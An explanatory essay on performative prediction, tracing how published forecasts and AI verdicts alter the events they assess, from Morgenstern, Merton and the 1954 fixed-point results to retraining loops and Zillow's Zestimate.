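# How publicly announced AI verdicts change the events they assess

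## What it means for a published verdict to change its subject

People who read a forecast may act on it in ways that change the outcome. Suppose a newspaper runs an AI system that estimates how likely banks are to fail, and it prints the system's estimate that a regional bank has a 60% chance of failing within the year. The bank is sound, and its chance of failing would have been about 5% if the paper had printed nothing. But some depositors read the estimate and withdraw their savings, others see the queue and join it, and the bank has to sell assets cheaply to raise cash. Its chance of failing is now 45%. If it does fail, the estimate will seem to have been accurate when it was printed.

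Economists, sociologists and philosophers have written about this effect since the 1920s, nearly always with human forecasters in mind. Machine-learning researchers began studying it seriously in 2020. They call it performativity, which *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) defines as a causal influence of predictions on what they predict.

### The basic terms

A *public verdict* is a forecast, rating or true/false judgment about a particular subject, published where people who can affect that subject will see it. The newspaper's figure is a public verdict, but it wouldn't be if a bank examiner had kept it private.

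The *baseline* is the probability of the event if no verdict is published, which is 5% for the bank. The *reaction function*, g(p), is the probability of the event once the forecast p is public, so for the bank g(0.60) = 0.45. If readers ignore a forecast, or can do nothing about its subject, g(p) equals the baseline for every p. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, gave the example of Halley's comet, whose orbit does not change when astronomers predict its return. A 60% forecast on the front page reaches different depositors than the same forecast in a paid newsletter, so g is specific to how a forecast is published and to whom.

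A verdict is *self-fulfilling* if publishing it makes it more accurate, and *self-defeating* if publishing it makes it less accurate. The bank forecast was self-fulfilling because it was 55 points too high before publication and 15 points too high afterwards. For a self-defeating verdict, suppose a navigation service announces a 20% chance of a jam on a bridge, which is correct for the usual traffic. Drivers then switch to the bridge, and the chance of a jam rises to 70%. So g(0.20) = 0.70, and the forecast's error has grown from zero to 50 points.

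Calling a prediction self-defeating or self-fulfilling is neither praise nor criticism. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of the machine-learning literature, gives two hospital examples. In the self-defeating case, a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be back, so staff arrange extra follow-up care and the patient stays well, as the hospital hoped. In the self-fulfilling case, a model predicts that a patient will die, so doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies.

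A philosophical definition from 1973 counted a prediction as self-fulfilling only if publishing it was enough by itself to bring the predicted event about. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, objected with an imaginary election. Voters who have made up their minds favour Smith over Jones by nine votes, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones wins only if all ten coins fall his way, a chance of 1 in 1,024. An analyst then predicts on television that Jones will win, and this brings out 18 extra Jones voters who had meant to stay at home. Smith now needs all ten coins to win. The broadcast has raised Jones's chance of winning from under 0.1% to over 99.9%, but the 1973 definition does not count the prediction as self-fulfilling because Jones could still lose. Kopec proposed asking only whether publication raises or lowers the probability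 of the predicted event.

For a flat prediction such as "Jones will win", that is the same as asking whether the prediction became more nearly true. For a percentage, it may not be. If the newspaper had printed a 10% chance of failure, and frightened depositors had pushed the real chance from 5% to 50%, publication would have made the printed figure much less accurate. Strictly, that forecast is self-defeating, even though publishing it made the bank more likely to fail. In such cases, giving the values of g is clearer than arguing over the label.

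Forecasters commonly check their *calibration*, or whether events they gave probability p happen in a share p of cases. The check uses outcomes observed after publication. Suppose the newspaper prints a 60% chance of failure for each of a hundred banks as sound as the first, and the runs are heavy enough that 60 of them fail. The system is perfectly calibrated at 60%, though only about five of the banks would have failed without the published forecasts.

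### Three kinds of subject

An election is a future event. When the forecast appears the result is still open, and on a known date it closes.

A firm's ability to pay its debts is a continuing condition, and how other people treat the firm is part of it. The same holds for a person who wants a loan. In a banking example from Fybish and Susnjak, a scoring model rates an applicant as likely to default, the bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments cause the default. A new verdict may then reflect the changed condition, and the cycle can repeat. The philosopher Ian Hacking described similar "looping effects" in the classification of people, in which people embrace or resist a label and the category itself changes over time.

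A fact-check can't change what a minister said in 2019, but it can change whether readers believe a claim about it, whether they share that claim, and whether its author deletes it, corrects it or repeats it more loudly. Each of these responses is an event with its own baseline and reaction function. They have to be kept separate from whether the claim is true, because a mistaken "false" label may cut sharing as much as a correct one, in which case a fall in sharing is no sign that the label was right.

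The wording of a claim does not always show whether a published verdict can change its subject. "This bank is insolvent" describes a continuing condition, even though it looks like a matter for a fact-checker. If a fact-checker wrongly confirms it, depositors may withdraw their money and make the bank insolvent within days.

### How an announcement reaches the outcome

The simplest way a published verdict can change its subject is by telling readers something they did not know, which leads them to change their plans. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) quotes a 1963 example by the philosopher Roger Buck, in which an economist predicts an oversupply of wheat and a sharp drop in its price. Growers believe the forecast and put their land to other uses, so the oversupply never happens.

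People also use verdicts to coordinate. A depositor who thinks the bank is sound still has a reason to withdraw if a front-page verdict makes it likely that everyone else will.

A verdict can also trigger a rule or a contract. If a loan agreement requires a firm to repay early once its rating falls below a set grade, the downgrade alone makes the loan due.

A published verdict may also change what people expect of themselves. Merton described an anxious student who is convinced they will fail an exam, spends more time worrying than studying, and does badly. A school that published predicted grades could lead students to the same conviction.

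Harel's definition requires that the people who react believe the prediction. That fits the growers and the student, but not the depositor who thinks the forecast is nonsense and joins the queue anyway, or the lender whose contract refers to a rating, whether or not anyone believes it. Discrediting a verdict may therefore not be enough to stop its effects. A bank run can continue even after a correction privately persuades every depositor, because each of them also needs some confidence that the others have heard it.

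Harel draws a useful boundary by requiring that people react to what the prediction asserts. A scholar might, for example, forecast how many papers will appear in certain open journals and publish the forecast in one of them. If the forecast would otherwise have been one too high, its own publication adds the missing paper and makes it true, without anyone reacting to what it asserts.

### Where the idea came from

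Oskar Morgenstern, the Austrian economist who later wrote the founding work of game theory with John von Neumann, raised the problem in a 1928 book. He had spent time at Harvard, where the Harvard Economic Service sold business forecasts based on three curves, for speculation, business and money. Morgenstern thought the economy was too complex for such curves, but his deeper objection was that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman 2014, *Fortune Tellers*). He compared the situation to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty each trying to guess what the other will do, and thought that adding more people only made it worse.

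The argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one Morgenstern drew. People do react to a published forecast, but their reactions can move the outcome towards the forecast as well as away from it. Economists showed in 1954 that, under fairly mild conditions, at least one possible forecast will still be correct after it is published.

According to one story, the Harvard forecasters had the same worry. The story is that in the summer of 1929 an assistant noticed that the charts pointed to a sharp downturn, and that Professor W. L. Crum withheld the finding because he feared a gloomy forecast from such an influential service would itself do harm. Fair, Shapiro and Dominguez (1986), in *Forecasting the Depression*, found only mild support for this in the data. The service's speculation curve did fall by more than 10% between March and June 1929, but two other stock indices show no such drop.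 And in April and May the service did warn its subscribers of a recession, though it had softened its tone by September.

In 1948, Merton gave the effect its best-known name, the self-fulfilling prophecy, which he defined as a false account of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example is a fictional bank that is solvent in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. He called the result a "reign of error" because the prophet can then cite events as proof. The definition by baselines is wider, since a forecast of failure can also be self-fulfilling when the bank already had a 40% chance of failing. Merton mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

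Merton's main subject was race. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying they were strikebreakers. The excluded workers then had little choice but to take jobs with employers whose staff were on strike. As evidence that the exclusion came first, Merton noted that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries whose unions had admitted Black workers. This is much stronger evidence than the parable of the bank because it compares what happened with and without the belief, although the unions that admitted Black workers may have differed in other ways.

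Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, used the term "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a theory, expectation or prediction on the event it describes, whether it helps to bring about the event or to prevent it. In the myth, the oracle's prophecy that Oedipus would kill his father sets off the events that lead to the killing. Popper was thinking partly of psychoanalysts, whose theories might influence the dreams their patients brought in as evidence. Merton had held that the effect occurs only in human affairs. In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, Popper recalled believing for a time that the effect separated the social sciences from the natural ones. He gave up this view because expectations can help to produce the expected result even in molecular biology.

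Buck's 1963 paper, "Reflexive Predictions", tried to state exactly when a prediction is reflexive. Its truth must depend on whether it was made public. Publication must have been necessary for the people involved to hold the beliefs they acted on, and they must have believed the prediction and acted on it (or would have, had they heard it). Buck added that something about the publication or its effects must be abnormal, or at least unexpected. Buck was concerned with testing theories. As Grünbaum put it in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"* (1963), such predictions expose the social scientist to spurious confirmation and disconfirmation.

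Kopec later gave a small example. Three people will each toss a coin to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst has a theory that the first person will vote for X, and so predicts that X will win. If the analyst keeps the prediction private, X wins with probability 3/4 if the theory is true and 1/4 if it is false. This ratio of 3 makes a win for X reasonable evidence for the theory. If the analyst instead announces the prediction and the second voter responds by choosing X, then X is certain to win if the theory is true and has an even chance if it is false, so the ratio falls to 2. Kopec gets a ratio of 4 with another reaction, which makes the win stronger evidence than it was without the announcement, and 3/4 with another, which makes a successful prediction count against the theory. If publication makes the event certain whether or not the theory is true, the ratio is 1 and a successful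 prediction is no evidence either way.

### What automation adds

All of this can happen with printed forecasts made by people. The Harvard Economic Service sent a weekly letter to subscribers who paid $100 a year. A newspaper's AI system could revise its figure for a bank within seconds of a new filing and show it to anyone, which would leave the bank and its regulator less time to respond before withdrawals begin. It could also cover subjects no analyst would have time for, including every small firm and every disputed post.

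If a hundred analysts study a bank separately, some of their mistakes may cancel out, but a single AI system passes the same mistake to everyone who consults it. How much a shared answer helps people coordinate depends on who can see it. A depositor who gets a gloomy reply in a private chat learns something about the bank. If the reply is public, the depositor also knows that other depositors have seen it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner contrast the problem in economics, where one central forecast moves the whole economy, with the problem in machine learning, where separate predictions each move one individual. An AI assistant that answers a million people about the same bank combines the two problems.

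Developers also retrain their systems on what happened, including outcomes the systems helped cause. Fybish and Susnjak call one form of this an outcome feedback loop. For example, a model's score leads to a high interest rate, the borrower defaults because of that rate, and the default goes into the data for the next model.

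## When a published forecast can still come true

Morgenstern believed that readers' reactions would make any influential forecast fail. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a forecaster who knows how readers will react can allow for the reaction and still be right. They distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. They asked when a public prediction will come true even though publishing it changes what happens. Herbert Simon answered the same question for election forecasts that year.

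A forecast that is correct after publication is a *fixed point* of the reaction function, meaning that g(p) = p. The newspaper's 60% forecast for the regional bank was not a fixed point, because the bank's chance of failing after publication was 45%.

### Why a correct forecast exists

The proof requires g to be continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the probability of the event jump. Let d(p) = g(p) − p, the amount by which the published forecast turns out too low. At p = 0, d is at least zero because no probability is below 0, and at p = 1, d is at most zero because no probability is above 1. Since d is also continuous, it must equal zero for at least one p from 0 to 1, and a published forecast of that p is correct.

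Simon's version of the argument, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner reproduce, uses a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. A diagonal line marks the points where the two are equal. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge, without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, has to touch the diagonal.

The same reasoning covers a vote share, a price or any other single quantity with an upper and a lower limit. A forecast for three candidates is a list of three probabilities, so a line in a square is no longer enough. For such cases, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous mapping of a solid shape such as a triangle into itself leaves at least one point in place.

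### Simon's election

Simon was interested in two ways voters might react to a poll. In a bandwagon effect, voters move towards the candidate who is ahead, and in an underdog effect they move towards the one who is behind.

Suppose a pollster knows that exactly 52% of voters intend to vote for candidate A, and there is a bandwagon effect in which every point that the forecast gives A above 50% adds 0.4 points to A's vote. If the pollster publishes 52%, A gets 52.8%. The correct forecast is the p that solves p = 0.52 + 0.4(p − 0.50), which is about 53.3%. If there is an underdog effect of the same size, publishing 52% gives A only 51.2%, and the correct forecast is about 51.4%. A wins in all these cases. But with the underdog effect, publishing 56% would cut A's vote to 49.6%, and A would lose.

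A bandwagon effect can occur even if voters do not enjoy being on the winning side. *Asymmetric Information and the Electoral Momentum of Public Opinion Polls* (Cukierman, 1986) models an election in which only some voters know how able the candidates are. The less informed voters reasonably treat a strong poll as a sign of ability, but they cannot fully distinguish ability from a shift in the public's political preferences. When preferences shift towards a candidate, these voters overestimate that candidate's ability, and the winning margin is larger than it would have been without the poll.

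### What the forecaster has to know

Grunberg and Modigliani used the price of a commodity as their example. Suppose growers plant more wheat when they expect a high price, so that a bushel sells for $12 minus the price they expected at planting. Without a forecast, growers expect last year's price of $4, and this year's price is $8. If an economist publishes a forecast of $8 and growers believe it, they plant heavily and the price falls to $4. If the economist corrects the forecast to $4, growers plant little and the price is $8 again. Further corrections would alternate between $8 and $4 forever, but a forecast of $6 would have been correct from the start.

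This kind of endless regress had led people to think correct public prediction might be impossible. Buck thought the 1954 theorem solved the problem when the successive corrections settle on a value, so that the forecaster eventually catches up with the public. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) answered that this was a tempting mistake, because their forecaster does not need to publish a series of wrong forecasts first. In the wheat example, the economist can solve P = 12 − P before publishing anything and then publish $6, even though the corrections never settle.

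The economist needs to know how much growers will believe the forecast. If they expect the average of the forecast and last year's price of $4, a $6 forecast produces a price of $7. The correct forecast in that case is about $6.67. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that a correct forecast may therefore exist without any forecaster being able to find it.

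A forecaster who is unsure how people will react may do better with a forecast that is wrong on average. Suppose growers react so that the price will be $12 minus either half the forecast or one and a half times the forecast, with equal probability. A forecast of $6 is right on average, because the price will be $9 or $3, and its average squared error is 9. A forecast of $5.65 has an average squared error of about 8.5, even though the price will then average $6.35. Growers react less to the lower forecast, so the two possible prices are closer together. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) finds more generally that, under squared error, a forecaster who knows the reaction should correct for it in full, but the best forecast is generally biased if the reaction is uncertain.

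Rochberg (1967), in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, quotes Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion that correct public prediction is possible if correct private prediction is. Grunberg and Modigliani wrote that their argument did not address whether private prediction is possible. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, later found that their conditional result does not hold in every market. In a model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

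A public forecast can sometimes come true even when the forecaster could not have predicted the outcome correctly in private. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, from people who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. If everyone imitates others and fully believes the forecast, announcing it can make it come true. For example, a forecaster who knew nothing about a bank's accounts could cause a run on the bank by predicting one.

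### A bank with three correct forecasts

The 1954 proof shows that there is at least one correct forecast, but there may be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give another example of a newspaper's AI system, which this time forecasts a run on a bank. Once the forecast is public, the probability of a run is

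g(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The forecast is correct when the part after the first p is zero, which happens at p = 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The newspaper could therefore print 10%, 60% or 90% and be exactly right.

Now suppose the newspaper starts with a different forecast, works out how likely a run would be if it published that forecast, publishes the resulting figure instead, and repeats the process with each new figure.

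| Corrections made | Starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.718 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.738 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.880 |

The forecasts drift to 0.1 from the lower starting point and to 0.9 from the higher one. They move away from 0.6 because g has a slope of 1.225 there, so each correction makes a small distance from 0.6 about 22% larger. At 0.1 and 0.9 the slopes are 0.4 and 0.64, so small distances shrink. A newspaper that kept revising its forecast would stay at 60% only if it hit that figure exactly.

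If g is never steep, a change in the forecast always changes the outcome by at most some fixed fraction, less than one, of that change. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that there is exactly one correct forecast and that repeated corrections lead to it from any starting point.

For the bank, however, checking the forecasts against events would give the newspaper very little guidance. Its largest possible error would come from printing 0%, which would produce an 8.1% chance of a run. If the newspaper covered 100 such banks, about 10 would have runs after it printed 10% for each, and about 90 would after it printed 90%, so both sets of forecasts would be calibrated.

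Choosing between those forecasts therefore means choosing how many banks suffer runs. Better data about the banks could not settle that choice, because the newspaper already knows everything about how they will respond. Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as a standard of honesty, since readers can rely on a forecast that matches the probability it produces. But they also say that a forecaster should prefer good fixed points to bad ones, and that one option is to use such a system only where there is a single, desirable fixed point.

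If the bandwagon effect were strong enough, a pollster's choice between correct forecasts could decide an election. Suppose 49% of voters intend to support A. Each point by which the published forecast is above or below 50% moves A's vote by 1.5 points in the same direction, up to a maximum of 15 points. A forecast of 34%, 52% or 64% would then come true if published. A would lose if the pollster published nothing or 34%, but would win if the pollster published 52% or 64%. Real voters may react much less strongly, but the example shows that an instruction to publish the correct forecast is not always neutral, because more than one forecast may be correct.

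### Reactions that jump

Critics of the 1954 proofs have mostly attacked the assumption of continuity. In a letter to a newspaper, *In short*, the cosmologist Barrow (1998) wrote that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". Vote shares do move in steps, because voters come in whole numbers, but in a large electorate this may matter very little. If a smooth curve describes the vote to within half a vote, the forecast where that curve meets the diagonal, the line on which forecast and result are equal, will be wrong by at most half a vote. A forecast probability can also vary smoothly, even though the event either happens or doesn't.

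The objection is much stronger when many people change their behaviour at the same figure. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* argues that the main burden of Simon's proof is sociological rather than mathematical. That seems right, at least about continuity, because mathematics cannot show whether people react smoothly, and institutions often prevent them from doing so.

For example, Perdomo (2025) notes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed threshold. Suppose a student has a 70% chance of graduating without help and an 85% chance with it, and counsellors help everyone whose forecast is below 80%. No forecast can be correct for this student, because any forecast below 80% leads to help and an 85% chance of graduating, while any forecast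 of 80% or more leads to no help and a 70% chance.

Only a downward jump, like the drop from 85% to 70%, can leave no correct forecast. In Simon's picture, the line starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. An upward jump cannot carry the line from above the diagonal to below it, so the line must still meet the diagonal. If a loan contract requires early repayment once a published default forecast passes 30%, the borrower's chance of default may jump up at that point, but a correct forecast will still exist.

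In Perdomo's example, the probability of the event drops slightly when the forecast p passes 0.5. The probability is g(p) = p + 0.01 for forecasts up to 0.5 and g(p) = p − 0.01 for forecasts above 0.5. Every forecast is wrong by exactly one percentage point, so g has no fixed point.

Perdomo avoids this problem by choosing the forecast at random. For example, half the time the forecaster publishes 0.5, and the event has a probability of 0.51. The other half of the time the forecaster publishes 0.501, and the event has a probability of 0.491. The average forecast and the average probability are both 0.5005, so the forecasts are calibrated on average, although each one is off by one percentage point.

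Separating the forecasts of exactly 0.5 from those of exactly 0.501 could reveal the errors. A one-percentage-point gap would reach twice the usual random variation with about 10,000 cases at each figure. Perdomo's result avoids the problem by using only checks that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. In any such check, the errors come closer to cancelling as the two figures move closer together.

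In the school example, the same trick is more troubling. The school would publish a figure just below 80% for two students in three and 80% for the rest. On average, 80% would graduate, as forecast. But the school would be deciding by lot which students got help, and the forecasts would be wrong by about five points for those who got it and ten for those who didn't.

### Finding calibrated forecasts without knowing the reaction

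The 1954 proofs show that correct forecasts exist, but they don't give a practical way to find one when the reaction to a forecast is unknown. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently by publishing forecasts and observing what happens. The forecaster doesn't need to know the reaction function, which can have any number of jumps.

The theorem uses a demanding form of calibration called *multicalibration*. Forecasts are multicalibrated if they match outcomes on average, overall and within every group on a list chosen in advance. For bank forecasts, the groups might include small banks, banks in one region, and small banks that received forecasts of around 20%. A system that was too pessimistic about small banks and too optimistic about large ones might match outcomes on average overall, but it would fail this test.

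Perdomo proves the theorem by treating the problem as a game. In each round, the forecaster publishes a forecast, and an opponent who has seen it chooses the outcome. Researchers already had methods that drive the forecaster's average error in every listed group towards zero, whatever the opponent chooses. These methods also work when the public reacts to forecasts, because the public can't produce any outcome that the opponent couldn't have chosen.

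One of these methods, called K29, uses its past errors to choose each new forecast. For each figure it could publish, it adds up the errors from similar cases that received similar forecasts. The total is positive if those forecasts were too low and negative if they were too high. K29 then publishes a figure where the total is zero, if there is one. If the total is positive at every figure, it publishes 100%, and if the total is negative at every figure, it publishes 0%. The next outcome then can't push the accumulated errors further in the direction they already lean, so they grow much more slowly than the number of cases.

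The search for a zero uses the same argument that proved the 1954 result. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had to assume that the public's reaction was continuous, whereas here the curve is the method's own running total, which its designers can make continuous.

After many rounds, the forecaster has one forecasting rule from each round. For each new case, the forecaster picks a rule at random and publishes its forecast. Perdomo shows that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as much data. With a list of 100 checks and 95% confidence, the guarantee for K29 allows an error of about 0.21 after 10,000 cases and about 0.02 after a million. Actual errors may be much smaller, but a forecaster who wants the guarantee needs a great many similar cases, which lenders and large school systems may have but national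 election forecasters do not.

The theorem also assumes that each outcome depends only on the facts of that case and the forecast published for it, so a forecast for one bank can't affect what happens to another. This assumption is plausible for many medical predictions, but less so for banks, where news of one run can start another.

### Why calibration is not enough

Perdomo's small example also shows that a calibrated forecast can be about as inaccurate as any forecast could be. When the forecaster randomises between 0.5 and 0.501, the event happens about half the time. The forecast is always close to one half and the outcome is always 0 or 1, so the squared error is about 0.25. Announcing 0 would have given the event a 1% chance of happening, and announcing 1 would have given it a 99% chance. In either case, the expected squared error would have been 0.01.

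A calibrated forecast can be uninformative even if it doesn't influence events. A weather forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every day may be calibrated over the year without helping anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. That forecast doesn't make the rain less predictable, but in Perdomo's example, the forecast of about one half makes the event a coin toss.

The forecaster could not discover this from past records. Someone who tested the rule "always announce 0" on events that followed forecasts of about one half would find a squared error of about 0.5, twice that of the existing forecasts. The rule does well only once the forecaster publishes its forecasts, because publication changes the events. Perdomo proves that this problem is general for yes/no events. If forecasts are multicalibrated against a set of alternative rules, no rule in that set will have a lower squared error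 on the data that the published forecasts produced.

Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster in such settings has to steer events as well as predict them. That follows from the example if minimizing squared error is the only goal, but it is much less clear that anyone should want a forecaster with only that goal. Announcing 0 and announcing 1 are equally accurate, but if the event is a bank run, announcing 0 prevents nearly all the runs, while announcing 1 causes runs at nearly all the banks.

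## Systems that learn from outcomes they have influenced

Developers of AI systems rarely work out a fixed point before they publish. They fit a model to past outcomes, publish its predictions, and later refit it to outcomes that those predictions may have influenced. In a 2020 paper that founded the theory of performative prediction, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt studied where this cycle leads.

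### The 2020 framework

A machine-learning model is a formula that turns facts about a case into a prediction. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters, written together as θ. A formula for house prices might have one parameter for floor area and another for age. Developers choose θ to make the average loss small, where the loss is a penalty for a wrong prediction, such as the squared error. The usual theory assumes that the data come from a fixed source, so a house would sell for the same price whichever model the developers published.

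The 2020 framework drops that assumption. Its *distribution map*, D(θ), gives the pattern of cases and outcomes that follows once developers put the model θ into use. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = average loss of θ on D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, changing the model changes both the predictions and the data that will test them.

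A model is *performatively stable* if no alternative has a lower average loss on the data that this model brings about. Developers who retrain a stable model on that data get the same model back. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk when each model is judged on the data it would itself bring about.

A stable model resembles the correct public forecasts of 1954, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the newer theory does not assume a perfect prediction is possible, even in private. It also allows publication to change both the facts that go into a model and the outcomes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a family who discover that a model of students' success counts the books in a home, and who buy more books, which changes the data even if nobody reads the books.

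In the basic framework, a given model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. This poorly describes a firm that has paid high interest for two years because of a bad credit score, since it will not get that money back if its score improves. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe later "stateful" versions of the theory that allow for such history.

### When retraining settles down

"Performative Prediction" (2020) proves that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model from any starting point if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how much the data shift when the model's parameters change, β limits how much the gradient of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss with respect to the parameters.

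The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average distance the points of one must move to turn it into the other. The constant β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The constant γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. When γ is large, a given change in the slope shifts the parameters at that lowest point only a little.

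In the proof, two models that differ by one unit bring about data that differ by at most ε. The slopes of the average loss on those two sets of data then differ by at most εβ, so the lowest points, which are the retrained models, are at most εβ/γ apart. If εβ/γ is below one, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, and by Banach's theorem retraining converges to a single model. After k rounds, the remaining distance to that model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the original distance. If εβ/γ is 0.4, at most about 1% of the original distance is left after five rounds.

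For a model that publishes a single number, with half the squared error as its loss, β and γ both equal one, so ε has to be below one. For the wheat growers who believed every forecast, ε was exactly one, which is why the forecast never settled despite repeated correction. If each extra dollar in the forecast had lowered the price by $1.20 instead of $1, the swings would have grown by 20% with each correction.

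Retraining can still settle above the threshold, but may not always do so in the same place. The bank with three correct forecasts, whose reaction function had a slope of up to about 1.25, is an example. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that the guarantee does not hold for a bowl-shaped loss if parts of the bowl are too flat. The improvement from each round of retraining has to outweigh the shift in the data that the new model causes.

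The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so the original theorem does not cover most modern systems. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this problem by letting the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. This also seems more realistic, because two networks with quite different parameters can produce identical predictions, and readers have no reason to react differently to them.

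### An invented street

Suppose a street has many identical homes, each of which would sell for $300,000 if nobody published an estimate. A website publishes an estimate of $330,000 per home. Buyers and sellers partly trust the estimate, so each home sells for 60% of $300,000 plus 40% of $330,000, or $312,000.

The website compares its estimate with the sale price and records an error of $18,000, although its true error is $30,000. It then uses that sale price as its estimate for the next home, which sells for $304,800. This time the recorded error is $7,200 and the true error is $12,000. The estimates are improving, but the website always records only 60% of its true error.

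The result depends on how much weight people give the estimate, which plays the part of ε here.

| Weight on the estimate | First sale | First recorded error | True error after 5 sales | True error after 10 sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $312,000 | $18,000 | $307 | $3 |
| 80% | $324,000 | $6,000 | $9,830 | $3,221 |
| 95% | $328,500 | $1,500 | $23,213 | $17,962 |
| 100% | $330,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
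| 110% | $333,000 | −$3,000 | $48,315 | $77,812 |

At a weight of 95%, the website records an error of half a percent, and its estimates hardly improve. At 100%, it records no error, so its actual error never shrinks. At 110%, each $1,000 of overestimate adds $1,100 to the price, perhaps because buyers take a high estimate as a sign of a rising market and bid past it. The website then records its estimate as too low, even though it was too high.

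Errors can also persist at lower weights if something keeps adding to them. Suppose the website adds $12,000 to each sale price because it wrongly expects the market to rise. With a weight of 40%, its estimates end up $20,000 too high, and with a weight of 80%, $60,000 too high. The recorded error is $12,000 in both cases. The website could notice that its estimates always exceed the sale prices and drop the extra $12,000, but it could not tell from its records whether the weight was 40% or 80%. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show that a record of the published predictions can reveal their effect under certain conditions, such as when the predictions include some randomness.

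An error may last longest when it prevents the outcome that would expose it. Fybish and Susnjak describe lenders whose later data include only the loans they approved. If a score wrongly rates a group of applicants as too risky, none of them gets a loan, so none can show that they would have repaid it. Even repeated retraining on the approved loans can't correct that score.

### Zillow's published estimates

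The American property website Zillow publishes the Zestimate, an automated valuation, for 104 million homes. It updates these figures using listing prices and sales, which the estimates can influence, so the Zestimate is a real example of the loop described for the invented street.

The best data on how Zillow's estimates influence home prices come from Fu, Jin and Liu's *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* (2022). They collected the Zillow pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. To detect the influence, they used three occasions in 2019 when Zillow changed its algorithm and many estimates moved suddenly, though the homes had not changed. Simply comparing estimates with prices would not have shown influence, since a good home has a high estimate and a high price anyway.

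When the Zestimate before listing was 1% higher, sellers asked for 0.733% more. Among homes listed within about a month of an algorithm change, where the comparison is most reliable, the figure was 0.579%. A 1% higher Zestimate after listing raised the final sale price by 0.081%. The sale-price estimate is much less certain because it is based on 1,059 sales and, without the June change, falls to 0.054%, too small to distinguish from zero. It also holds the listing price fixed, so it leaves out any effect the Zestimate has on the sale price through the listing price.

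Fu and colleagues then put their estimates into a simulation of 10,000 similar homes and raised all the Zestimates by an average of 20%. Prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 simulated weeks, because each step passed on only part of the error. Errors in single homes mattered even less, because the algorithm averages over many comparable homes and the errors partly cancel.

They looked for the same fading in real prices after the United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020. In some postcodes, homes already on the market sold for more than expected, and in others for less. Listing prices in the first group were about 4% higher than in the second in May and June and about 5% higher in July and August. By September the gap was under 3% and no longer statistically significant. This pattern fits the simulation, but it is a weak test of the Zestimate's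 role in the fading. The price comparisons were too imprecise to rule out a gap of several percent at the end of the year, and no postcodes without Zestimates were available for comparison.

In *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, Malik and Manzoor (2023) give a more worrying account. Their model uses the same weighted average as the invented street, and they agree that an error in one home's estimate fades. But they are concerned that the weight itself may rise. People rely more on an algorithm when its reported errors are small, and their reliance makes those errors smaller, because the errors are measured against prices the algorithm has influenced.

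At first the reported error is larger than the true one, because sale prices vary for reasons unrelated to a home's value. As reliance grows, the reported error falls below the true one. In the simplest version of the model, this happens with a weight of only about 7% on the algorithm's estimate if its errors are as large as the sellers' own. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* proves that complete reliance is always a possible end point, and that it is the only one if the algorithm's errors are small enough compared with the sellers'. At that point estimates match sale prices exactly, but neither has any relation to what homes would have sold for without the algorithm.

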